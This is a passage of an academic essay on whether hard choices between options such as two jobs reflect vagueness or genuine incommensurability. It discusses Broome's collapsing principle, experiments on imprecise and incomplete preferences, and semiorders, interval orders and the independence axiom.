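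Broome intends the collapsing principle to hold for every comparative, such as "redder" or "more impressive". Its appeal comes from cases where y is definitely not better than x, but x may be better than y. Then x has the higher standing, and it is puzzling how it could without being better. The principle is equivalent to saying that if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it is also indeterminate whether y is better than x.

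Suppose a hard gap around K has vague edges. For instance, let the lower limit on the permissible weights be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.41, and add 1.2 to both of J's scores. The improved J is better than K if the limit is 0.41, but neither is better if it is 0.39. So it is indeterminate whether the improved J is better, but K is definitely not better, since most of the permissible weights favour J. The special version then implies that the improved J is better than K after all. The same reasoning applies to every borderline case at the upper edge, and at the lower edge with the jobs exchanged, so a hard gap must have sharp edges.

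Few people would accept that a higher degree of betterness already makes an option better. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* compares a job in philosophy with banking jobs that pay from $10,000 to $1 million a year. It is hard to believe that there is an exact salary at which the banking job stops being incommensurate with the philosophy job and becomes better. Broome concludes that there are no hard gaps.

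Even if the principle is true, the argument excludes only pairs that are definitely incommensurable, as Rabinowicz (2009) points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. A pair could still be incommensurable on some sharpenings of "better" and ranked on others.

### What the general version does to 0.71

Broome stated the general version in terms of degrees of truth: if "x is better than y" is truer than "y is better than x", then x is better than y.

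If the shares of weights are degrees of truth, this makes J+ better than K, because 0.71 is greater than 0.29. By symmetry, it also makes K+ better than J. Even raising both of J's scores by 0.01 would be enough, since the degrees would be about 0.504 and 0.496. The result agrees with the ranking by total score, except that it leaves open how J compares with K, so it fails test 1.

The general version also conflicts with the degrees it starts from. If J+ is better than K, that claim is true and its degree should be 1, but a degree of 0.71 was supposed to mean that the claim is only partly true. To avoid the conflict, each pair would need either the degrees 1 and 0 or two equal degrees. But as J improves, the degree to which it is better than K rises and the degree to which K is better than J falls. The two degrees can therefore be equal at only one point, and the general version would shrink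 the zone of vagueness to that point.

Jobs with three attributes raise another problem for the general version. In the earlier voting cycle, L was better than M, M than N, and N than L, each to degree 2/3. The general version implies that all three comparisons are simply true. Broome can't accept this, because he holds that every comparative is necessarily transitive. So either the general version is false or these shares are not degrees of truth.

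### Counterexamples to the special version

The special version doesn't have these consequences, but it faces counterexamples, the first of which Erik Carlson gave in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has greater rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. If it does, Alf is better than Beth, and if it doesn't, they are equally good. Beth is definitely not better, so the special version implies that Alf is better, although this was supposed to be indeterminate.

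Broome replied that the example assumes what it is meant to show. If the collapsing principle is true, whether a feature contributes to value can't be indeterminate in this way, and he saw no reason to think it can be. Henrik Andersson, in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015), defends the principle but concludes that the debate seems to reach a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle.

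In the 1997 essay, Broome gave an argument based on choice. According to Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Broome thought it would be impermissible to hire someone in Beth's position over someone in Alf's. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that Alf is better. Hiring him is the safe choice because he is at least as good as Beth whether or not rhetorical skill matters.

Gustafsson published a counterexample in 2013 in which it is clear what matters. Baldness definitely makes someone a worse cavalier, and two prospective cavaliers are alike in every other relevant respect. One is definitely not bald, and the other is a borderline case. The borderline man is not the better cavalier, but it is indeterminate whether he is worse, because it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Even if he is balder than the other man, that need not make him worse, because in the example it is being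 bald that counts against a cavalier.

Elson's example has a similar structure, but he uses it to derive a contradiction. When he chooses a holiday destination, he prefers large countries to countries that are not large. Size makes no other difference to him, so he does not prefer Russia to the United States on grounds of size. Suppose China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, France is a borderline case, and the three are otherwise equally good.

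- Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France may be better than Ireland. The special version implies that France is better. Since only being large could make it better, France must be large.
- France is definitely not better than China, but China may be better than France. The special version implies that China is better, so France must not be large.

Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, thinks one can block the contradiction. Perhaps a borderline-large country is already better than one that is not large, in which case France can be better than Ireland without being large. He agrees that the Collapsing Principle is implausible, and uses the cavaliers to show this.

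Broome now sides with Elson. Each sharpening of "large" divides countries into large and not large, and for Elson all countries in the same group are equally good. If France is a borderline case, at least one sharpening puts it in the same group as Ireland, so France is not definitely better than Ireland. Gustafsson's proposal would therefore change the preference Elson described.

### How common are the exceptions?

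Broome accepts that the collapsing principle is not always true, but he still finds it attractive and thinks it may hold in common cases. He regards Elson's example as exceptional and highly contrived, because on every sharpening, all the countries that are not large are equally good. He says he doesn't know of a more natural property with this feature. The example also doesn't contain a hard gap, since any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is definitely equally good.

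But the feature may be less unusual than he thinks. Suppose someone has two job offers that differ only in where the office is, and cares whether they can walk to work but not how long the walk is. One office is clearly too far to walk to, and the other is a borderline case. Then the first job is definitely not better, and it is indeterminate whether the second is. Many people have yes-or-no requirements like this, and most of them have vague limits.

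Elson also describes a comparative that depends on a vague category. Suppose a country's military strength depends only on how many men of military age it has, and 57-year-old men are borderline cases of military age. If two countries differ only in that the first has 20,000 more 57-year-old men, the second is definitely not stronger, but it is indeterminate whether the first is stronger.

J and K are not like this, because every improvement to J makes it better on every sharpening. They could be a common case in which the principle holds. But someone who believes in hard gaps can say that the vague edge of a gap is another exception. The counterexamples show that an option can have the higher standing without being better, so Broome needs a reason to think this never happens at the edge of a gap.

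In all the counterexamples so far, it is indeterminate whether one option is better than the other or just as good. Rabinowicz finds Carlson's examples convincing, but notes that a defender of hard gaps needs a case that is indeterminate between "better" and "incommensurable". He finds one in population ethics. Suppose that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse if the person's well-being lies within a neutral range, and that the upper limit of this range is vague. Adding a person whose well-being is near that limit definitely doesn't make the world worse, but it is indeterminate whether the new world is better than the original or incommensurable with it.

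This wouldn't persuade Broome, who denies that adding a person at any level is definitely neutral in this sense. But Rabinowicz also shows that the description is consistent. In his model, each sharpening is a set of permissible preference orderings. For the jobs, one sharpening could permit weights from 0.39 to 0.61 and another only weights from 0.41 to 0.59. J+ and K are on a par under both. J with an improvement of 1.2 is on a par with K under the first and better than K under the second. The model therefore contains a hard gap with vague edges, and only something like the collapsing principle would give us a reason to reject it.

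### A weaker principle

Carlson stated a weaker version of the principle in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013):

x is at least as good as y whenever "y is better than x" is false but "x is better than y" is not.

Here "at least as good" means "better or equally good". This version is compatible with all the counterexamples except Rabinowicz's. Alf is at least as good as Beth, and France is at least as good as Ireland, on every sharpening. But this version still rules out hard gaps with vague edges, because on some sharpenings the option at the edge is neither better than the fixed option nor equally as good.

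In *A More Plausible Collapsing Principle* (2018), Andersson and Herlitz argue that this version is at least as intuitive as the original. Neither Broome nor Carlson finds it independently attractive. Broome thinks there are no grounds for keeping the weaker principle if the original is false.

Broome seems right about this. The original principle was attractive because the asymmetry suggested that x is better than y. Since the counterexamples show that x need not be better, it is hard to see why the asymmetry should still rule out incommensurateness.

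Whether the weaker principle holds also depends on the point in dispute. If every sharpening is a complete ranking, the principle holds, because an option that is not worse on any sharpening is at least as good on all of them. The weights give complete rankings of this kind when each is a sharpening. The principle can fail only if some sharpening leaves the two options unranked, which those who believe in hard gaps think is possible. They therefore have no reason to accept the principle unless they have already given up their view.

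### Is there a gradation inside the gap?

Broome now relies mainly on a second argument. As we move up the chain, each version of J is better than the one before, and it also seems to compare more favourably with K. If there is a zone of hard incommensurateness, every version of J in it is definitely neither better nor worse than K. All these versions then have the same status in relation to K, and the gradation seems to stop until we leave the zone.

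Vagueness can explain the gradation through a principle that Broome calls greatervaluation. It applies to any property F:

X is more F than Y if X is F on every sharpening on which Y is F, and also on some sharpening on which Y is not.

J+ is better than K at weights above about 0.458, and J++ is better than K at weights above about 0.417. J++ is therefore better than K at every weight where J+ is, and at some others too. By greatervaluation, J++ is "more better than K" than J+ is.

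Broome used to think that greatervaluation was generally true, but credits Henrik Andersson and Ruth Chang with showing him that it is not. Some properties have degrees that don't come from vagueness, as when one definitely red colour is redder than another. These degrees can override those that vagueness would produce. In Elson's holiday example, France is a good destination on some sharpenings and Ireland on none, so greatervaluation would make France better than Ireland, although this is indeterminate. Broome now uses the principle only to explain how vagueness can produce a gradation, which doesn't require it to hold in every case.

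He doesn't regard the argument as conclusive, since a believer in hard gaps could supply a gradation by other means, but he says this would take more assumptions and more theory. Rabinowicz's model needs little extra. J++ ranks above K in every permissible ordering in which J+ does, and in some others. This is the same comparison as in greatervaluation, with permissible orderings in place of sharpenings, and the model already uses these orderings to define "better". One can also measure the gradation, as Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz did in 2022 when they introduced degrees of incommensurability. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2024) calls the introduction of these degrees a step forward.

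Broome could object that this is a gradation in what people may prefer, not in betterness. On Rabinowicz's account, "J+ is better than K" and "J++ is better than K" are both simply false. But Rabinowicz analyses betterness in terms of permissible preference, so he can say that the gradation we notice is one in permissible preference. The argument has more force against a view like Raz's, on which nothing else can be said about how the options compare.

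Chang has argued against the view that hard cases are vague. Suppose two players have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald". If they classify a borderline case differently, they have no real disagreement, and either could have tossed a coin. But if they have to decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo is more creative, she thinks they could have a substantive disagreement and a coin toss would be inappropriate.

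Elson replies that this is hard to combine with parity. If both players know that neither artist is more creative, neither player can have a reason based on creativity to put Mozart in the "more creative" pile. He adds that "bald" and "more creative" differ in many ways, including how many dimensions they have, so the contrast may not be due to vagueness. Gradation also weakens Chang's argument, because tossing a coin to classify a borderline case of baldness seems wrong too if the man is very nearly a clear case.

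Elson's own case for vagueness relies on exchange rates between attributes, not on the collapsing principle or gradation. These rates are often vague, which already makes some comparisons indeterminate. Since we need vagueness anyway, those who believe in hard gaps have to explain why we need hard gaps too. This is a good reason to try vagueness first, but it doesn't show that there are no hard gaps.

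### Degrees without the collapse

The idea behind greatervaluation also lets us compare degrees of truth without numbers. We can call one claim truer than another only if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true, and on some others. "J++ is better than K" is then truer than "J+ is better than K". But "J+ is better than K" is not truer than "K is better than J+", because each is true at some weights where the other is false.

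If we compare degrees in this way, the general version of the collapsing principle no longer makes J+ better than K. It applies only when K is better at no weight and the version of J is better at some, which is exactly when the special version applies. The voting cycle causes no problem either, because each of the three jobs is better than each of the others on at least one weighting. A supporter of Broome can therefore accept both the principle and the gradation if they allow that some degrees of truth are not comparable. The numbers 0.71 and 0.29 would then be measures of sets of weights, not degrees of truth.

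Anyone who wants 0.71 to be a degree of truth has to reject the general version, which seems a small loss, because a claim can be truer than its rival without being true. They can still accept the special version for these jobs. When J has improved by 1.2, the degree to which K is better reaches 0 and the degree to which J is better reaches 1. Below that point, neither degree is 0, so the special version never makes a job simply better just because it is better to a higher degree.

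## Do people's choices show the patterns these models predict?

An experiment can show what people prefer or judge, but not which option is better. Someone may hesitate between jobs J+ and K because neither is better, because they have overlooked a reason, or because they are tired of answering questions. Experiments still matter because the small-improvement argument relies on judgements that most people are supposed to share. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, report results that challenge the common claims that a failure of transitivity underlies hard choices and that it is inappropriate to settle them at random. They also doubt that the experts' intuitions behind these claims are representative.

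The models predict different reactions when an experimenter gradually improves one of two options. In a semiorder, the person remains indifferent until the improvement passes the threshold, and then always prefers the improved option. In a multi-utility model, the person can stay undecided through several improvements, even though each one is obvious when they compare the option before and after it. If degrees of betterness are choice frequencies, the person chooses the improved option more and more often.

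A multi-utility model does not predict how often someone will choose each of two unranked options, so it needs an extra rule. If people toss a fair coin, they should choose J+ over K no more often than they choose J over K. If they instead apply a randomly chosen weight from 0.4 to 0.6 each time, they will choose each option as often as the share of weights that favour it, which is 71 per cent for J+ over K. This second rule is a random utility model, in which people's utilities vary from one occasion to the next and they choose whichever option has the highest utility at the time.

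### Lines that differ by a pixel

Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, ran an experiment similar to Luce's example of the row of coffee cups. Their 113 subjects compared a 240-pixel line with one 1 to 30 pixels shorter, and earned more for choosing the longer line. Each subject saw each of 12 pairs ten times. Five times they had to choose a line themselves, and five times they could instead let the computer toss a coin to choose.

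When subjects had to choose, they picked the longer line on 50 per cent of trials if the difference was 1 pixel, 69 per cent if it was 5, 80 per cent if it was 9, and 99 per cent if it was 30. Individual subjects did not always treat the same pair in the same way. In 518 cases, a subject used the coin toss at least once for a given pair, but they used it on all five trials in only three of those cases. Fixed thresholds that differ between people could produce the averages but not this inconsistency, because a person with a fixed threshold should treat the same pair in the same way every time.

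Subjects knew that one line was always longer, which gave them a reason to avoid the coin toss. Even so, the same person used the coin toss on some trials and not others, which is hard to explain unless the threshold varies from trial to trial. A model with a varying threshold would lose the sharp boundary that Luce wanted.

### Why similar options are easier to compare

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo used rectangles, which, unlike lines, can differ in shape as well as size. Prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. When two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, the inmates chose each half the time. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both and closer in shape to one of them. The inmates chose it 85 per cent of the time over the rectangle with the similar shape, but only 67 per cent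 of the time over the other, although the difference in area was the same.

Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found the same pattern in 2012 with lotteries, which are more like the two jobs. They adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then offered a third lottery that dominated the low-risk one. The students chose this third lottery over the low-risk one 95 per cent of the time, but over the high-risk one only 78 per cent of the time.

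The improvement therefore affected the students' choices, which counts against the idea that people toss a fair coin between unranked options. But the average does not show that each student's choices shifted gradually. The improvement could have led 56 per cent of the students to choose the improved lottery every time, while the rest still chose it half the time.

Choices in both experiments violate strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. It resembles premise 4 of the small-improvement argument, since it requires an improved option to be chosen over a rival at least as often as over its own earlier version.

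In 1958, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen used a small-improvement example against this condition, with two bundles of goods instead of the jobs. A weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, requires only that the frequency of choosing x over z be higher than the lower of the other two frequencies, unless all three are equal.

He and Natenzon prove that choice frequencies on a finite set satisfy this weaker condition exactly when they fit the moderate utility model:

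frequency of choosing x over y = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here u is a utility function, d is a distance that measures how different the options are, and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. The same difference in utility has less effect when the options are less alike.

For the jobs, let u be the average score, so J and K are both worth 7 and each small improvement adds 0.5. Let the distance be 0.2 between two versions of the same job and 1 between a version of J and a version of K. If F is the standard normal distribution function, the person chooses J+ over J 99 per cent of the time, but J+ over K only 69 per cent of the time. The person chooses J++ over K 84 per cent of the time and J+++ over K 93 per cent of the time.

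We can also derive a yes-or-no relation from the model by counting x as better than y when

u(x) − u(y) > t × d(x, y).

The threshold here grows with the distance between the options. The relation is transitive because the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. If t is 1.2, J+ is better than J, since 0.5 is greater than 0.24. J++ is not better than K, since 1 is less than 1.2, but J+++ is better than K. The relation passes all of the first four tests, and no single threshold can do that.

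Similarly, one job is better than another at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 when its average score is higher by more than a tenth of the gap between its advantages on the two attributes. That gap is 0 for J+ and J, because J+ is ahead by 0.5 on both attributes. For J+ and K the gap is 12, so the threshold is again 1.2.

Random utility models and moderate utility models are not equivalent in general. A random utility model can reproduce the earlier voting cycle among jobs L, M and N, in which the person chooses each job over the next two-thirds of the time. No moderate utility model can, because in these models a person chooses one option over another more than half the time only if the chosen option has the higher utility.

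In Amos Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, a person decides by the most important attribute unless the difference on it is below a threshold, and in that case decides by the next attribute. Suppose three jobs score (7, 5), (6.5, 6) and (6, 7), with the more important attribute first and a threshold of 0.8 on it. The person prefers the second job to the first and the third to the second, because the differences on the first attribute are too small to count. But they prefer the first job to the third, because those two differ by 1 on the first attribute, so their preferences form a cycle. In 1969 Tversky reported cycles like this in choices between gambles, among subjects he had selected because they seemed prone to them. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that such data are largely compatible with transitive preferences that vary from one choice to the next.

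A lexicographic semiorder is a poor model of vague betterness, whatever explains Tversky's data. It is not a strict partial order, and it makes J better than K simply because 10 is much more than 4.

### How far can one option improve before people decide?

Experimenters can also ask people directly whether they are unsure. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, did this with lists that compared a lottery with sums of money rising in steps of 50 pence. In each row, subjects could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. The analysis covers 79 subjects and 33 lotteries, though no subject saw all the lotteries. On average across lotteries, 87 per cent of the subjects who saw a lottery were unsure over some range of sums.

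Each list makes a chain of small improvements to one option, the sum of money, while the lottery stays fixed. Someone who prefers more money to less, but is unsure whether they prefer the lottery to £15, £16 or £17, shows the 3+1 pattern that semiorders exclude. The ranges of sums people were unsure about were often wide enough for this, with an average width of £6.72 for an 80 per cent chance of £30.

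The averages also suggest the mutual-improvement pattern. The unsure range ran from roughly £14 to £20 for an 80 per cent chance of £30, and from roughly £12 to £19 for a 76 per cent chance. If we start with the 76 per cent chance and £15, raising the sum to £18 does not make the money better than the lottery, and raising the chance to 80 per cent instead does not make the lottery better than £15. Interval orders exclude this pattern. The evidence would be stronger if it came from individual subjects' answers, since averages can show a pattern that few people have.

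Similarity seems to matter here too. The unsure range was about 25 per cent of the gap between the best and worst prizes for the lotteries furthest from certainty, but only about 15 per cent for lotteries with an almost certain outcome, which are much like a fixed sum of money.

Subjects had no financial reason to report their uncertainty accurately, and some may have reported it to be helpful. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) replaced the "not sure" answer with a choice that affected payment. In each row, subjects picked a whole number from 0 to 10 that set their chances of receiving each option. Someone who maximizes expected utility would mix the options only in a row where they are indifferent, and a list can have at most one such row.

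Agranov and Ortoleva analysed the choices of 148 subjects, 79 per cent of whom randomized over a range at least once. In each row of one list, subjects chose between a sum of money and an even chance of $20 or nothing. Those who randomized over a range in this list did so, on average, for sums from $5.30 to $11.90, about half of the rows. People can easily tell that $11 is better than $6, so a threshold for noticing differences in money cannot explain a range this wide.

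### Noise or no preference?

The moderate utility model fits the experiments with rectangles and lotteries, yet its utility function ranks every option. J+ is above K in this ranking, and the person sometimes chooses K only because the two are hard to compare. Indecision might therefore be noise around a complete ranking. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) replies that preferences also change systematically with how the options are presented. That counts against purely random error, but not against a complete ranking that depends on presentation.

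Repeated choices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that people will sometimes choose K over J+. Ranges are more informative. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that, in the usual models, noise is greatest near indifference and fades as the difference in utility grows, whereas their subjects randomized over wide ranges. The numbers subjects picked also changed in an orderly way down each list. Of the 51 subjects who switched back and forth at least once in ordinary lists, 45 also had ranges, so some apparent mistakes may have been deliberate.

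However, deliberate randomization doesn't show that a person's ranking has gaps, because someone with a complete ranking can rank a mixture of two options above both of them. In Qiu and Ong's experiment, many subjects were willing to pay to randomize, which is hard to explain as noise but is what we would expect from someone who ranks the mixture highest.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could mix the two bets. They also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize with a known probability. They could report a range of those probabilities for which they would accept a fair coin toss between the bet and the lottery.

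Suppose someone reports a range from 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. They then choose a coin toss between the left bet and a 54 per cent lottery over the lottery itself. The toss gives them a 77 per cent chance of winning if the left shape is larger and a 27 per cent chance if the right one is. The same toss with the right bet reverses these chances. If their preferences are complete and favour mixing, an even mixture of the two tosses should be at least as good as the 54 per cent lottery. But the mixture gives them only a 52 per cent chance of winning, whichever shape is larger.

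Halevy and colleagues found that many choices fit ordinary expected utility. The rest were often incompatible even with a very general class of complete preferences that favour mixing. This is the best evidence here that some people lack a ranking. But the uncertainty is about a fact, since one shape really is larger, so the finding is stronger evidence for incomplete preferences than for gaps in betterness.

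*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives some evidence that tastes can be the source of incomplete preferences. In an online experiment, over 1,300 people ranked gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's future word of the day was a verb. They could skip a comparison if they did not know which gamble they preferred. The researchers estimated each person's preferences, used the estimate to predict what that person would choose in another question, and based the payment on the predicted choice.

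In the main sample, 39 per cent of subjects skipped at least one comparison because they said they could not rank the gambles, but such skips made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. They were more common when the gambles were far apart. Among subjects who were certain how likely the word of the day was to be a verb, 36 per cent still reported that they could not rank some pair. Results were similar when the gambles used a stated probability instead of the word of the day. Halevy and colleagues object that this method does not guarantee honest answers, and that subjects who strictly prefer to randomize cannot get the algorithm to do so for them.

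When Nielsen and Rigotti made the same people choose, 95 per cent reversed at least one strict preference. They treat this as indirect evidence of incompleteness, partly because the reversals were most common in the comparisons that other subjects had reported being unable to rank. But the same pattern would appear if people had complete preferences and made more random errors on harder comparisons. So the reversals are weaker evidence of incompleteness than the skipped comparisons, and 95 per cent is probably a poor estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences.

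Studies of how choices change with experience could help separate the explanations, but their results differ. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the share of subjects who violated transitivity at least once fell from 25 to 12 per cent over the experiment, although nobody was forced to choose. This suggests that some subjects were discovering or constructing their preferences as they went. Cubitt and colleagues found no such trend. When their subjects valued 14 of the lotteries again, the average unsure range widened for seven and narrowed for seven. Wider ranges also went with larger changes between a person's first and second valuations of the same lottery. Being unsure and choosing inconsistently are therefore related, but lasting uncertainty is hard to dismiss as a mistake that people correct with practice.

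## When does a complete ranking reappear?

Someone who cannot directly rank two jobs, J and K, may still get different results when comparing each with other jobs. If all these differences favour K, there is a case for ranking K above J. A model that leaves some pairs unranked can therefore imply a complete ranking of the same options, though sometimes only when we add lotteries. An optimizer could act on such a ranking, but its existence also casts doubt on whether those pairs were really unrankable.

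### Ranking two options through the others

In the trace of an order, x ranks at least as high as y if x is better than everything y is better than, and everything better than x is also better than y. Two options tie in the trace if each ranks at least as high as the other, which makes them perfect substitutes in Scott and Suppes's sense.

In a semiorder with a threshold of 0.3, where J has the value 7, K 7.25 and J+ 7.5, the only ranked pair is J+ over J. The trace places K above J because J+ is better than J but not better than K, and neither J nor K is better than anything. It places J+ above K because J+ is better than J and K is not, and nothing is better than J+ or K. The trace therefore ranks them J+, K, J, the same order as their values.

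The trace of a semiorder ranks or ties every pair. If x has at least as high a value as y, then x is more than the threshold above everything that y is more than the threshold above, and anything more than the threshold above x is also more than the threshold above y. The result also follows from the axioms without numbers, because they rule out every conflict that would stop the trace from comparing x and y. Scott and Suppes's second axiom rules out x being better than something that y is not better than while y is better than something that x is not better than. It also rules out the corresponding conflict over what is better than x and y. The third axiom rules out x being better than something that y is not better than while something is better than x but not better than y.

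Interval orders need not satisfy the third axiom, so they can contain the last kind of conflict. They have two complete rankings, one by what each option is better than and one by what is better than it. The first follows the lower ends of the ranges and the second follows the upper ends, with ties where no option in the set separates two ends. The ranges used earlier for the jobs give this result:

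| Job | Range | Better than | Worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| J+++ | 8.4 to 8.6 | J, J+, J++, K | none |
| J++ | 7.9 to 8.1 | J, J+ | J+++ |
| J+ | 7.4 to 7.6 | J | J++, J+++ |
| J | 6.9 to 7.1 | none | J+, J++, J+++ |
| K | 6.0 to 8.2 | none | J+++ |

Ranking the jobs by which others they are better than gives J+++, J++, J+, then J and K tied. Ranking them by which others are better than them gives J+++, then J++ and K tied, then J+, then J. The two rankings disagree about J+ and K, so the trace leaves that pair unranked. But it places K below J++ and above J, even though K's range overlaps both of theirs.

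Those two verdicts depend on which jobs are in the set. If we add a job with the range 6.4 to 6.6, J is better than the new job and K is not, so the trace no longer ranks J and K. If the set contained a job for every possible range, the trace would amount to comparing both ends of the jobs' ranges, the repair that Rabinowicz and Chang considered for Gert's model.

Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke (2003), in *Preference Modelling*, distinguish interval orders from semiorders by a condition on thresholds. An interval order can give each option its own threshold. To get a semiorder, an option with a higher value must also have at least as high a sum of value and threshold. If each option's range runs from its value to that sum, ranking options by the lower ends of their ranges never conflicts with ranking them by the upper ends.

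Öztürk and colleagues also describe structures with a relation of "weak preference", for people who hesitate between preference and indifference. In one, a person weakly prefers an option if its range overlaps the other's but is higher, and is indifferent only if one range lies inside the other. Erik Carlson used a similar idea, "almost better than", to define parity.

The trace is incomplete whenever the mutual-improvement pattern occurs. J+ is better than J and K+ is not, while K+ is better than K and J+ is not, so the trace cannot rank J+ and K+. For the same reason, it cannot rank J and K. If these four jobs are the whole set, the trace places J+ above K. Adding a job K− that scores 0.5 less than K on both attributes removes this ranking. K is better than K−, but J+ is not, because at a weight of 0.4 on the first attribute J+ is worth 6.9 and K− is worth 7.1. When the set contains jobs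 with every possible pair of scores, the trace of the multi-utility order ranks one job at least as high as another only if it is worth at least as much at every weight, so the trace does not give a complete ranking.

### Is the trace a ranking of value?

Hiroki Nishimura proposed in 2018 that we use the trace, which he calls the transitive core, to judge what is good for a person whose indifference is not transitive. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, applies this proposal to lotteries. In Koida's model, a person prefers p to q if

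E_p(u) > E_q(u) + δ(p, q),

where the threshold δ depends on the direction of the change from q to p but not on its size. A change that improves every attribute can have a low threshold, and one that improves some attributes and worsens others can have an infinite one.

For example, suppose one job is better than another only if its value is more than 0.3 higher at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A version of J with both scores raised by 0.1 is then not better than J, and J and K are also unranked. If the set of possible jobs is rich enough, the trace places the improved J above J, because its value is higher at every weight, but still leaves J and K unranked. Koida proves that, in general, the trace in this model is the order given by unanimous expected utility. Apart from boundary cases, the trace ranks every pair that is unranked because of a finite threshold, but no pair that is unranked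 because of an infinite one.

This lets us distinguish two explanations of "neither is better". If the trace ranks a pair, the original gap may have been a failure to notice a difference, and an optimizer that can measure the difference has a reason to act on it. If the trace leaves the pair unranked even when the set contains every possible option, better measurement will not help. The test works only if differences below the threshold matter, as they do when the threshold describes limited perception. But someone who derives a semiorder from satisficing, as van Rooij does, could deny that a higher place in the trace makes one satisfactory job better than another.

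### Mixing both options with the same lottery

The independence axiom from the multi-utility theorem also restricts thresholds. For "better than", it requires that for any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability α above 0 and below 1,

p is better than q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is better than αq + (1 − α)r.

Here αp + (1 − α)r is a lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Since both mixtures give r in the same circumstances, r should not affect which of them is better.

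Suppose the threshold is 1, and two options have utilities of 2 and 0. The first is better because the difference of 2 exceeds the threshold. If we mix each option half-and-half with the same third lottery, the difference in expected utility falls to 1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the first mixture is not better than the second. The same happens with any positive threshold if we mix in enough of the third lottery, so independence holds only if the threshold is zero. According to Koida, Peter Fishburn showed in 1968 that a semiorder on lotteries becomes a complete ranking if it satisfies independence.

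Interval orders have the same problem, and the small-improvement case is enough to show it. J+ is better than J, and K is unranked with both. Consider four lotteries over these three jobs, with their expected values at the two extreme weights:

| Lottery | J | J+ | K | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 6.525 | 7.725 |
| A+ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 6.65 | 7.85 |
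| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 7 | 7 |
| B+ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7.125 | 7.125 |

A+ differs from A only in giving J+ instead of J with probability 1/4, so by independence it is better. B+ is better than B for the same reason. A+ and B both give J with probability 1/2, and otherwise A+ gives J+ and B gives K. Since J+ is not better than K, A+ is not better than B. Similarly, B+ and A both give J with probability 1/4 and J+ with probability 1/4, and otherwise B+ gives K and A gives J. Since K is not better than J, B+ is not better than A. These four comparisons form the mutual-improvement pattern, which no interval order contains.

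The argument used only independence, and the values in the table confirm its result. So the original small-improvement case, in which only one job improves, produces the mutual pattern when we add lotteries. This undermines the defence of ranges that treated K as a government post with a fixed salary. Ranges can represent those jobs, but if independence holds, they cannot represent the lotteries over them.

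For an order defined by unanimous expected utility, we can say exactly what being an interval order requires. Suppose two functions disagree about p and q: u gives p the higher expected value, and v gives q the higher one. Suppose also that every function ranks some lottery b above another lottery a. Let ε be a small probability, and define

p₀ = (1 − ε)p + εa and p₁ = (1 − ε)p + εb

q₀ = (1 − ε)q + εa and q₁ = (1 − ε)q + εb.

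Every function ranks p₁ above p₀ and q₁ above q₀. But if ε is small enough, v still ranks q₀ above p₁, and u still ranks p₀ above q₁. Neither improved lottery is better than the other unimproved one, so the forbidden pattern appears. An interval order of this kind therefore cannot have functions that disagree. All its functions must rank lotteries in the same way, which means that they differ only in their zero point and their unit. In effect there is one utility function, and it ranks or ties every pair. (This has nothing to do with Broome's collapsing principle, which is about vagueness and does not involve risk.)

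Independence holds even when the functions in a set disagree. Mixing J+ and K with the same third lottery multiplies the difference between them at each weight by the same positive number, so the weights that favoured J+ still favour it. The share of weights in its favour therefore stays at 0.71, so a fuzzy relation based on these shares also satisfies a version of independence.

### Weakening independence

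Some authors keep the threshold and weaken the axiom. As Koida explains, *Linear Utility Functions on Semiordered Mixture Spaces* (Vincke 1980) applies independence only to the trace. In the example with a threshold of 1, the first mixture is not better than the second, but the trace places it higher because its expected utility is greater. Under this axiom, the trace is an ordinary expected-utility ranking. Koida objects that preferences are easier to observe in a person's choices than the trace is, so an axiom about preferences is more compelling. Koida's own axiom allows mixing to turn a preference into indifference, but not indifference into a preference.

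Nakamura's *Expected utility with an interval ordered structure* (1988) represents interval orders on lotteries by an expected utility and a threshold that is also a linear function of the lottery. Each end of a lottery's range is therefore the average of the corresponding ends of its outcomes' ranges. Manzini and Mariotti's *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (2008) also derives a linear interval order, from several axioms of the sure-thing type.

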